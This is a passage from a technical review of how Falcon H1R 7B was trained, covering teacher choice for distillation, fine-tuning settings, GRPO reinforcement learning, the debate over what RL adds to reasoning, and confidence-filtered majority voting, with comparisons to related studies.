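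A larger experiment provides a check on this explanation. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained each of five students separately on each teacher's solutions. They also built mixed datasets by choosing one solution per problem from among the 11 teachers' solutions. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks for four of the students. The first row is the mean of the 11 single-teacher results.

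| Training data | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher, mean of 11 | 54.3 | 46.6 | 23.0 | 71.5 |
| One teacher, best of 11 | 61.9 | 52.0 | 28.2 | 77.4 |
| Mixed, chosen at random | 53.9 | 45.7 | 22.1 | 70.2 |
| Mixed, chosen to suit the student | 61.4 | 53.2 | 28.5 | 78.6 |

A random mixture does much worse than the best teacher, as TII found, but comes within about a point of the average teacher. Most of the deficit therefore comes from including weaker teachers, and clashing styles can explain only a little of it. TII's result may have the same cause, since it compared its mixtures with the best single teacher. The last row shows that a mixture can match or beat the best teacher if the developers choose each solution to suit the student. These mixtures contained only mathematics, so a mixture across domains might do more harm.

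To choose the solutions, Yang and colleagues computed a rank-surprisal ratio for each one:

RSR = Σ rank(token) / Σ surprisal(token)

A token's surprisal is the same negative logarithm used as the SFT loss, computed before any training. Its rank is its place in the student's list of likely next tokens, with 1 for the most likely, and the method caps ranks at 100. A solution has a low ratio if the student would be unlikely to generate it but ranks most of its tokens near the top of that list. Across the 11 teachers, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' results, compared with 0.23 for the teachers' own benchmark scores.

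Strong models are often mediocre teachers. In the same experiment, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 91.2 on the benchmarks, and its Qwen2.5-7B student scored 45.0. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 82.5, but its student reached 52.0. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored higher on their target benchmarks. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that operate a computer through text commands. Of the teachers it tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved the fewest tasks but produced the best students.

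Researchers disagree on how to find a suitable teacher in advance. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, have each candidate rephrase a sample of problems and pick the one whose wording is most predictable to the student, so that the student can concentrate on learning the solution. Yang and colleagues found that predictability alone was a poor guide, because highly predictable solutions contain little for the student to learn. Both findings may hold, since Jin and colleagues measure only 100 tokens of rephrasing and Yang and colleagues measure whole solutions. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection*, use the student to screen possible continuations as the teacher generates a solution, and report a gain of about 5.9 points over standard training on a teacher's solutions.

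The teacher can also affect what a model costs to run. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students reasoned at about the same length as their teachers, and the student of the strongest teacher seemed to pick up its reasoning length but not its accuracy. Falcon H1R's long traces may therefore be due in large part to a teacher that TII has not identified.

### Learning rate and solutions per problem

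TII settled the rest of the recipe through ablations, trial runs that change one choice at a time. Chaabane and colleagues say which options worked best but give no scores, so readers can't tell how large the differences were.

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the parameters. TII searched for the best value on a tenth of its data and found that rates higher than usual for SFT gave faster learning and better results. It chose 1,024 × 10⁻⁶. Guha and colleagues used 80 × 10⁻⁶ for their largest datasets, but the two figures are not directly comparable because TII applies its rate through µP, a set of scaling rules that it had already used for the Falcon-H1 family. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that the best rate normally changes with the width of a model's layers. µP divides the rate for the hidden layers by their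 width, so that developers can find a good value on a small model and reuse it on a large one. TII's figure is therefore a starting value that the rules adjust for different parts of the model, and most of the parameters may have received much lower rates.

Outside research supports the general finding. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7B mathematics model with settings from an earlier study and got an average score of 48.3. With a learning rate ten times as high, they got 53.8. They also halved the batch size and changed the learning rate schedule for the second run, so the higher learning rate may not explain the whole gain.

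TII also compared 4, 8 and 12 solutions per problem. Twelve worked best, and the extra solutions helped more on harder problems. Chaabane and colleagues suggest that the student benefits from seeing several valid routes to an answer. They do not say whether they held the total number of examples constant. If they did not, the 12-solution runs had three times as much data as the 4-solution runs, and the gain could simply come from more training.

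Guha and colleagues fixed the total number of solutions, so more solutions per problem meant fewer problems. The number per problem hardly mattered. On science questions with exact duplicates removed, the average score was 35.0 with one solution per question, 35.8 with four and 36.2 with 16. For mathematics, four was best and 16 came second. They chose 16 anyway because it let them build a larger dataset from the same questions. Repeated sampling therefore seems to be mainly an easy way to get more data when good problems are scarce. It may also help more on hard problems, but only TII has reported that benefit.

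### Hard problems and the share of mathematics

TII gave hard problems more weight in training. It judged difficulty by how often a model solved the problem or by the length of the solution. Hard problems got a weight of 1.25 to 1.75 and medium ones a weight of 1, while easy ones were cut to 0.5 or removed. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 would raise the hard problems' share of the training from a third to a half and lower the easy problems' share to a sixth. Chaabane and colleagues report "notable performance boosts" from this weighting but give no figures.

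Guha and colleagues found the same. Of their two best methods for selecting questions, one kept those that a language model rated hardest, and the other kept those to which a language model gave the longest answers. Compared with random selection, these methods improved average scores in mathematics and code by 4 to 6 percent.

Jin and colleagues estimate difficulty before the teacher has written full solutions. They shift the student's parameters slightly and measure its loss on the first 100 tokens of each solution. They then drop the easier group of problems from each source and take more from the harder sources. With 5,000 examples chosen partly in this way, they matched OpenThinker-7B, which was trained on 89,000 mathematics examples. But OpenThinker-7B belongs to the first OpenThoughts generation and scored 25.3 on AIME25, against 53.3 for its successor, OpenThinker3-7B. OpenThinker-7B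 also learned from DeepSeek-R1, whereas Jin and colleagues used QwQ-32B, so the better teacher may partly explain why they needed fewer examples. Their results don't show that a few thousand examples could have replaced TII's millions, especially as scores on most of Guha and colleagues' benchmarks were still improving at a million examples.

Using length as a sign of difficulty favours long solutions, and a student that imitates them will write long ones too. The evidence on whether this is worthwhile is mixed. When Guha and colleagues removed every trace longer than 8,192 tokens from a set of 12,000 traces, the average score fell from 51.4 to 42.3, although this also made the set smaller. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites studies in which small students learned better from short solutions and got sharply worse after training on even a little long material. TII's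 model is at the large end of what such studies call small, and it was trained on far more data.

TII started with a mixture consisting mostly of mathematics, then raised the share of code and other reasoning while keeping mathematics the largest part. This mixture beat both more even ones and ones centred on code, but TII again published no scores. Chaabane and colleagues conclude that mathematical skill carries over to other domains better than the reverse.

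The results of Guha and colleagues support only half of that conclusion. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored after training on 31,600 examples from one domain, with QwQ-32B as the teacher. The first row averages the scores they report for the model before training.

| Training data | Code | Mathematics | Science | All eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 46.3 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
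| Mathematics only | 10.9 | 71.6 | 53.2 | 44.2 |
| Code only | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 | 44.2 |

Training on mathematics greatly improved the model's science results but made it worse at code. Training on code improved mathematics, science and code, and the two approaches had equal overall averages. TII always kept some code and science in its mixture, so its choice may still be right for Falcon H1R. Guha and colleagues themselves settled on 71 percent mathematics, the ratio from their previous dataset.

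### The training run

The final run made three passes through 3.1 million examples in batches of 512, or about 18,000 training steps. The learning rate rose over the first 4 percent of the steps and then followed a linear schedule. The standard context length was 36K tokens. A few examples were as long as 48K, and TII trimmed the ends of these to make them fit. This removed their last steps and final answers, so the model could learn only the earlier reasoning from them.

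TII ran the training on 256 H100 GPUs. Traces of this length take a lot of memory, so the software split each one between two GPUs. The engineers had to modify the Falcon-H1 block for this, because both attention and Mamba need information from earlier in the text, which may be on the other GPU.

OpenThinker3-7B, the final model of Guha and colleagues, is a useful comparison because its developers used SFT alone and published their data:

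| | Falcon H1R 7B, first stage | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Falcon-H1-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Examples | 3.1 million | 1.2 million |
| Passes through the data | 3 | 5 |
| Batch size | 512 | 512 |
| Solutions per problem | 12 | 16 |
| Teacher | not named | QwQ-32B |
| Wrong solutions | mostly removed | kept |
| AIME25 | 79.6 | 53.3 |

Falcon H1R 7B and OpenThinker3-7B have similar training recipes, but their scores are 26 points apart. TII used more than twice as many examples and a different starting model. It also allows up to 65,536 tokens per attempt in its standard AIME tests, twice the limit for OpenThinker3-7B. Nobody has tested how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

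### Giving every token equal weight

Chaabane and colleagues give a numerical result for only one SFT experiment, which concerns how the software averages the loss. In data-parallel training, each GPU processes different examples and computes its own average loss, and the software then averages these losses across GPUs. This works well if all GPUs hold similar numbers of valid tokens, which are the tokens that count towards the loss. The text of the problem, for example, does not count. TII's data ranges from short chat replies to traces of more than 30,000 tokens. With 256 GPUs working in pairs, a batch of 512 gives each pair only four examples, so the number of valid tokens can differ widely between pairs.

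Suppose one GPU holds short replies totaling 1,000 valid tokens and another holds a long trace with 30,000. Ordinary averaging gives each GPU half of the total weight, so each token has a weight of 1/2 × 1/1,000 = 1/2,000 on the first GPU and 1/2 × 1/30,000 = 1/60,000 on the second. Each token in the short replies therefore has 30 times as much influence on the model as each token in the long trace.

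TII's balanced loss divides by the number of valid tokens on all GPUs together:

L⁽ʳ⁾ = R × Σᵢ ℓᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ mᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ / (ε + Σᵣ Σᵢ mᵢ⁽ʳ⁾)

Here r identifies the GPU (in TII's run, a pair of GPUs) and R is the number of them. The loss on token i is ℓᵢ, and mᵢ is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Multiplying by R cancels the later averaging across GPUs. In the example, the first GPU adds up the losses on its 1,000 tokens and multiplies the sum by 2/31,000, and the second does the same with its 30,000. After the software averages the two results, each token has a weight of 1/31,000. The first GPU's share falls from 50 percent to about 3 percent.

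With this correction, accuracy on AIME25 was 4 to 10 percent higher throughout the first 3,750 steps, roughly the first fifth of the run. If TII means percentage points, the gain is one to three of the exam's 30 problems. TII does not report whether the gap lasted to the end of training. The correction also shifts weight towards long reasoning and away from short replies, so one would expect it to help most on a mathematics benchmark.

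*Tulu 3* (2024) had already described the problem in Transformers, a widely used library, and avoids it by summing losses instead of averaging them. Limozin and colleagues found it in three training libraries, including early versions of verl, the library TII used. Correcting it alone raised their average over six benchmarks only from 48.3 to 49.1 and did not improve AIME25 results. Their data were all mathematical solutions of at most 8,192 tokens, so the imbalance between GPUs was probably much smaller than in TII's mixture of chat replies and very long traces. Llama-Factory, which Guha and colleagues used for OpenThoughts, had the same fault, which may have affected some of their comparisons between short and long solutions.

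## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

In the first stage of training, Falcon H1R imitated another model's solutions. In the second, it tried to solve new problems itself, while software checked its answers and adjusted its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. Chaabane and colleagues used it mainly to raise pass@1, but also to control response length.

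### From 16 attempts to an update

TII used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). At each step, the model writes 16 attempts at every problem in a batch of 128. Software then gives each attempt a reward, normally 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At an average of 20,000 tokens per attempt, the model generates about 41 million tokens in one step.

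The software next works out how each attempt did relative to the others at the same problem. This is the attempt's advantage:

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. In general, when a share p of the attempts is correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)).

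| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

Rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones have a large effect. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

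Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so when an attempt reaches the right answer despite faulty steps, those steps get full credit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that if sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does, GRPO gives sound reasoning a positive advantage on average and unsound reasoning a negative one. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail, for example when a model has a mistaken habit that happens to produce right answers.

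To turn advantages into an update, the software adjusts the parameters to increase this quantity:

J = average over attempts and their tokens of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL + γ × entropy

Here ρ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. Increasing J makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely. The clip function limits ρ to a range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token from a correct attempt has become 20 percent more likely, a further increase adds nothing to J, which limits how much a single batch can change the model. The KL term penalises drift from a fixed reference model, typically the model before RL, and the entropy term rewards spreading probability over more tokens.

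### TII's changes to GRPO

Several of TII's changes come from *DAPO* (2025), an open RL recipe from a team at ByteDance and several universities. In the team's first runs, the model's attempts at some problems became almost identical, which left little to compare. The team attributed part of the problem to the upper limit on ρ. With ε at 0.2, one batch can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to only 0.012, while a token at 0.9 could in theory go to 1.08, so the limit doesn't restrain it, since a probability can't exceed 1. The team raised ε to 0.28 for the upper limit and kept it at 0.2 for the lower one, because loosening the lower limit would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. TII adopted both values.

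This small difference compounds over successive batches. If a token's probability starts at 0.01 and rises by the maximum amount in ten batches in a row, it reaches about 0.06 under the old limit and about 0.12 under the new one. Throughout TII's run, however, the software clipped less than 1 percent of updates, so the exact limit probably had only a small direct effect.

TII also dropped the KL penalty, again following the DAPO team, who reasoned that a model learning to write long traces has to diverge far from the initial model. An experiment in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supports this choice. With a small KL penalty, pass@1 was about the same, but the model solved far fewer problems at least once in 128 attempts. TII also removed the entropy term because entropy stayed stable without it.

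Truncated importance sampling corrects for slightly different token probabilities in two programs, a fast one that generates the attempts and another that trains the model. It multiplies each token's update by a weight, which is the training program's probability for that token divided by the generating program's. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, for example, give a weight of 1.5. TII capped the weight at 2 so that a few badly mismatched tokens could not dominate a training step.

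Training adds a supervised fine-tuning loss on the model's own correct attempts. Chaabane and colleagues say this speeds up learning, but they don't give the weight of the added loss.

The last change concerns problems where all 16 attempts succeed or all fail. These are common when a model is strong. If it solves a problem 95 percent of the time, all 16 attempts succeed in 44 percent of groups. Such groups have no advantages to learn from, but they can still affect training through other terms, such as the loss on correct attempts. TII tried replacing these problems with new ones until the batch was full, accepting a smaller batch, and filling the gaps with copies of successful attempts. Replacing the problems gave the most stable training. It also produced more attempts than a batch needed, so TII cached the surplus for later batches, which cut generation calls by about 30 percent. TII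 limited the cache's size and could refresh it periodically, because attempts from an older version of the model are less useful for updating the current one.

TII gives no scores for these changes, but the DAPO team measured some of them on a 32B model. Increasing the upper clipping limit raised the model's AIME24 score from 36 to 38, and refilling batches raised it from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any change. The team added the changes one after another, so each gain partly depends on the order.

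TII's list omits one of the DAPO team's corrections. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens within each attempt before it averages over attempts, so each token in a long trace counts for less. TII had corrected a similar imbalance in supervised fine-tuning. The DAPO team gave all tokens equal weight. Chaabane and colleagues' RL formula still has the standard averaging, and they don't say whether they changed it.

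TII tested the main settings. Going from 4 attempts per problem to 16 made the attempts more varied and improved results, but 32 took much longer to generate without a significant further gain. A limit of 48K tokens per attempt worked better than 24K. TII set the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, to 0.85, compared with 0.6 in its benchmark tests. At about 0.85, accuracy on AIME24 starts to fall moderately while variety increases a great deal. The final run used 256 H100 GPUs.

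### Filtering problems with eight trial attempts

TII removed every problem that also appeared in the fine-tuning data, so that the model could not earn rewards by recalling solutions. It also excluded mathematics problems whose answers its rule-based checker could not verify reliably. It first estimated difficulty from published ratings, pass rates or a language model's prediction, depending on what was available.

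The fine-tuned model then made eight attempts at each remaining problem, with up to 32K tokens per attempt:

| Result of the eight attempts | What TII did with the problem |
|---|---|
| All correct | Removed it |
| Some correct | Kept it |
| None correct, all cut off at the token limit | Removed most, kept a small random sample |
| None correct, same wrong answer four or more times | Removed it |
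| None correct, otherwise | Kept it |

Chaabane and colleagues don't explain why they drop problems on which the model gives the same "wrong" answer at least half the time. A likely reason is that when a strong model repeats an answer that often, the answer key may well be wrong, and training on it would reward the wrong result. The rule also removes problems that reliably trick the model, but these would have been useful only if some later attempt avoided the mistake.

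Eight attempts give only a rough measure of difficulty. A problem that the model solves 5 percent of the time has a 66 percent chance of producing no correct answer in eight attempts, yet a group of 16 attempts would include at least one success 56 percent of the time. This is a good reason to keep some problems with no successes. A problem that the model solves 90 percent of the time has a 43 percent chance of producing eight correct answers, in which case TII would discard it. Problems also become easier as the model improves, so batches still need refilling during training even if the problems were filtered beforehand.

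### How software scored the answers

For math problems, the software extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one, first as text and then as a mathematical expression. If neither matches, the software checks the answer again with Math-Verify, which TII had also used to check its fine-tuning data. A correct answer written in an unusual form can therefore still earn the full reward.

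For code, the software finds the program in the response, identifies its language and runs it in an isolated environment called Sandbox Fusion. The attempt earns a reward of 1 only if the program passes every test that is run. To save time, TII ran a random selection of each problem's tests, up to a set number, so a program could earn the full reward despite a bug that only an omitted test would expose.

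Science answers are harder to check by rule, because many are phrases or explanations. TII gave a language model the question, the extracted answer and the reference solution, and used its verdict as the reward. In all subjects, the software also penalised incoherent text, mixed languages and responses that did not separate the reasoning from the answer as required.

TII trained the released model only on mathematics at this stage. It used the rewards for code and science only in the experiments that led to that decision.

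### Mathematics, code or science

Chaabane and colleagues ran RL on each subject separately and on two combinations of subjects, continuing each run until it stopped improving. The table gives the best results they observed, and its last column is the average of the three scores.

| Training after SFT | AIME25 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
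| None | 79.6 | 64.6 | 60.4 | 68.2 |
| Mathematics only | 83.1 | 68.6 | 61.3 | 71.0 |
| Code only | 79.2 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 69.9 |
| Science only | 77.7 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 67.4 |
| Mathematics, then code | 82.1 | 69.6 | 62.2 | 71.3 |
| Mathematics and code mixed | 79.7 | 67.1 | 61.4 | 69.4 |

RL on mathematics alone improved code performance by 4.0 points, almost two thirds of the 6.2 points gained from RL on code. RL on code did not improve mathematics or science. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, Guha and colleagues found that training on mathematics alone made a model worse at code. Falcon H1R had already been trained on a lot of code in its first stage, and perhaps RL on its own attempts weakened that knowledge less than imitating a teacher would have.

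Science training lowered two scores and raised the third by only half a point. TII suspects that the problems covered too little of the subject or that the language model's verdicts were too unreliable. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it changed both the subject and the type of reward.

The mixed run improved AIME25 by only 0.1 points, even though every batch included mathematics problems. Each batch had fewer of them than in the mathematics-only run, which would slow progress, but TII says it trained until the gains levelled off. Chaabane and colleagues conclude only that mixing offered a limited advantage.

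Training on mathematics and then code gave the best average, 0.3 points ahead of mathematics alone. The technical report's heading for this run reverses the order, but the description and results table both put mathematics first. TII released the mathematics-only model because adding the code stage lowered the average over the report's wider set of benchmarks. It has not published the two-stage model's scores on that wider set, so outsiders can't tell how large the drop was. The code stage also required more computation.

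Many of the gaps in the table are small enough to be chance. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the rise from 60.4 to 61.3 is fewer than two questions. TII also took each run's best result on benchmarks it used to present the finished model, which tends to inflate the scores a little. The code gains from both mathematics and code training are large enough to take seriously, but the two best runs are too close to rank reliably.

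### New abilities or more reliable ones

TII cited a study by Yue and colleagues as its reason for starting with supervised fine-tuning. The study set off a dispute about what RL can add to a model. It compared models before and after RL by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL models led at k = 1, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, code and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell.

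RL can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After RL, it solves A in 90 percent and B in 0.1 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model has only a 23 percent chance of solving B, so average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 61 percent.

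Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not add new ways of reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions, though they checked only two AIME problems. Six RL algorithms, including GRPO, gave similar results. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions scored higher than its base model at every k. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly concluded that current RL methods mostly preserve the range of problems a base model can solve rather than extend it.

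Wen and colleagues object that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 whole numbers, so random guessing would have a 64 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. The researchers counted an attempt only if its answer was right and an 8B language model judged its reasoning correct. On that measure, a 32B model trained by RL beat its base model at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and 2025. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

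Guessing explains part of the original result, but probably not all of it. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover in code, where a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. They also read the reasoning on the AIME24 problems that the models solved least often. Excluding one unclear case, they found at least one valid solution from the base model for five of six problems. The sample is tiny, but people read the solutions, whereas Wen and colleagues relied mostly on a small language model and checked some of its judgments by hand.

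Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a problem with five steps. A model that gets each step right 30 percent of the time solves the whole problem in 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent, of attempts, and will usually fail 128 times in a row. If RL raises each step to 70 percent, the success rate becomes 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. They call this a new ability, even though the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, the model could solve the problem all along, because 1,024 attempts at the old rate would include at least one success 92 percent of the time. For someone who asks only once, the increase from 0.24 to 17 percent matters far more than whether it counts as a new ability.

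To test the idea, Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems and then gave them problems with two to five operations. The success rate on the longer problems was close to the product of the success rates on the individual steps. Some individual skills got worse during this training, because GRPO improves the average reward, which can rise even when performance on some types of problem falls.

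Other studies disagree on how far practice with separate skills carries over to combinations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After RL, their models could handle more numbers and expression structures they had not seen in training, though some lopsided structures remained difficult. *OMEGA* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for mathematics. RL greatly improved individual skills, but models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

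An experiment by Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, suggests why results vary so much. They fine-tuned a 1.5B model on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve by working either forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each method suited one type of puzzle. When trained with RL on harder puzzles, models that had seen only one method levelled off at about 50 to 60 percent accuracy. Those that had seen both reached at least 95 percent, mostly because RL taught them which method to use when. No new method appeared in any run. RL also made the existing methods more accurate, but only when its puzzles were harder than those used in fine-tuning.

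On this account, the supervised stage determines which methods RL has to choose from. TII's twelve solutions per problem may have helped here.

The limit may also depend on how long the training lasts. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on a puzzle in which the usual tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. The models could learn to switch from a group of attempts only if at least one attempt switched and won. Half the runs learned to switch when the expected number of such groups over a run was about 35. The share was one in ten at 10 groups and nine in ten at 80. No run learned one version of the puzzle with the normal amount of training, but 15 of 20 did with four to eight times as much.

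They also found that, for a fixed total of attempts, many small groups worked better than a few large ones. With 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 16, but only one of ten with groups of 256. This fits TII's finding that 32 attempts per problem was little better than 16, though a puzzle model with at most 85 million parameters is very different from Falcon H1R.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a related explanation for the conflicting results. Early in training, RL mostly strengthens tokens that are already likely, which can narrow the range of problems a model solves. Once the probabilities of those tokens level off, longer training can make less likely but better tokens more probable and widen the range again. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the weakness of standard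 RL to the hardest problems, from which a model could learn the most if it produced any correct attempts.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked at which tokens RL changes. On 120 AIME problems, RL had raised the pass@1 of a 4B Qwen3 model from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They let the base model write the solutions but used the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4 percent of positions. This recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the RL model always did, recovered 35 percent of the gain alone. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5 percent of the problems and the RL model 61.4 percent, a further sign that RL had somewhat reduced the variety of the model's solutions. Changing a few tokens can still have a large effect because everything after them changes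 too. The combined solutions, for example, were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

That model went straight from base training to RL. Falcon H1R had already learned from its teacher to write long, self-correcting traces, so RL had less to bring out. This is one plausible reason its AIME25 score rose by only 3.5 points.

TII has not published pass@k scores for Falcon H1R before and after RL, so there is no direct evidence of which side of the dispute the model supports. The closest evidence comes from the run that trained on mathematics first and then code. Before the code stage, TII retested the model on its code problems and found that it could now solve many that the fine-tuned model had failed, although RL had so far used only mathematics. TII allowed eight attempts per problem, so the improvement could easily reflect greater reliability, such as a success rate rising from 5 to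 30 percent. Testing both versions of the model with hundreds of attempts per problem would settle the question. Greater reliability is valuable for TII's intended use in any case, because a vote among many traces succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one.

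## Sampling many solutions and stopping the unpromising ones

In TII's main demonstration of Falcon H1R, the model starts 512 reasoning traces for each problem. The software stops most of them early and picks the answer by a vote among those that finish. Falcon solved 29 of the 30 problems on each of AIME24 and AIME25 this way, using about 3 million tokens per problem.

### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the answer that the most traces reach. If a model solves a problem in 40 percent of its attempts and its mistakes vary, with no wrong answer appearing more than 10 percent of the time, a vote over 512 traces is almost certain to be right, because the share of correct answers will rarely be more than a few points from 40 percent. If the model is right 30 percent of the time on another problem but gives the same wrong answer in 45 percent of attempts,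 the vote is almost certain to be wrong. Voting pushes the score on each problem towards 0 or 100 percent, so the average rises only if scattered mistakes are more common than shared ones.

On competition mathematics, a vote among many sampled solutions is usually more accurate than a single attempt. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Think with Confidence* that voting among 512 traces raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME25 from 68 percent to 82 percent. The 30 problems took 277 million tokens, or about 18,000 per trace. Their method, DeepConf, is meant to make voting more accurate with less computation by leaving out traces in which the model showed low confidence.

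### Token and group confidence

DeepConf needs no extra training, because it uses probabilities that the model computes anyway. The confidence at position i is

Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j)

where the sum runs over the k most likely next tokens and Pᵢ(j) is the probability of the j-th of them. The conference version of the paper, by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), specifies k = 20.

The formula gives a high value when one token dominates, because the other candidates' tiny probabilities have large negative logarithms. If all 20 candidates are equally likely at 5 percent each, the confidence is log 20, or about 3.0, the lowest possible value. If one token has 99 percent and the other 19 share the remaining 1 percent equally, it is about 7.2. Averages over real traces are higher, mostly in the teens. The measure depends on how the probability is spread across the candidates, not on which token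 the software then picks.

A single uncertain token means little, since any solution has points where several continuations are reasonable. DeepConf therefore averages over a sliding window of the latest n tokens, which gives the group confidence:

C_G = (1/n) × sum of Cᵢ over the latest n tokens

TII used n = 2,048. A trace's score is its lowest group confidence across all positions of the window. Fu and colleagues chose the minimum because an average over a long trace can hide one bad stretch that spoils the solution. Such stretches are typically full of words like "wait" and "think again".

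Using the minimum also lets the software stop unpromising traces early. The minimum can't rise as a trace grows, so once a window scores below the cut-off, the trace's score stays below it. Stopping there loses only a vote that the filter would have discarded.

### Where TII set the cut-off

For each problem, Falcon first wrote 16 complete warm-up traces, and the software set a threshold from their lowest group confidences. The software then started the other 496 traces and stopped any trace as soon as its group confidence, measured over the latest 2,048 tokens, fell below that threshold. Chaabane and colleagues allowed up to 64K tokens per trace, except for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (32K) and the two Qwen3 models (40K), which have shorter maximum contexts.

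Chaabane and colleagues describe the threshold differently from the original method. Fu and colleagues define it as the (100 − η)th percentile of the warm-up scores, where η is the percentage of traces to keep. With η = 10, the threshold is the 90th percentile, which only about two of the 16 warm-up traces reach, so the software will stop roughly nine in ten of the later ones. With η = 90, the threshold is the 10th percentile and the software stops about one in ten. Chaabane and colleagues write that they set the threshold "at the η-th percentile" with η = 10%. Read literally, this is the lenient 10th percentile, but they call it "aggressive filtering", which fits only the 90th.

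The token counts all but settle the matter, because both teams ran three of the same models with 512 traces. The table gives totals in millions of tokens:

| Model and benchmark | Fu and colleagues, all traces complete | Fu and colleagues, strict threshold | TII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME24 | 232 | 150 | 138.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME25 | 277 | 178 | 177.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, AIME24 | 355 | 151 | 145.5 |
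| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, AIME25 | 401 | 185 | 174.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME24 | 200 | 140 | 134.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME25 | 243 | 169 | 174.8 |

TII's token counts are within 8 percent of those for the strict threshold. The lenient threshold saves very little, and Qwen3-32B still used 194 million tokens on AIME24 with it. TII almost certainly used the strict one, the 90th percentile, and described it imprecisely.

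The match also suggests that TII left out DeepConf's rule for stopping sampling once one answer has at least 95 percent of the vote. The strict-threshold figures above come from runs without this rule. Adding it cut Qwen3-32B's total on AIME24 from 140 to 66 million tokens without changing accuracy. TII doesn't mention such a rule, so Falcon apparently started all 512 traces even on problems where the first 16 agreed.

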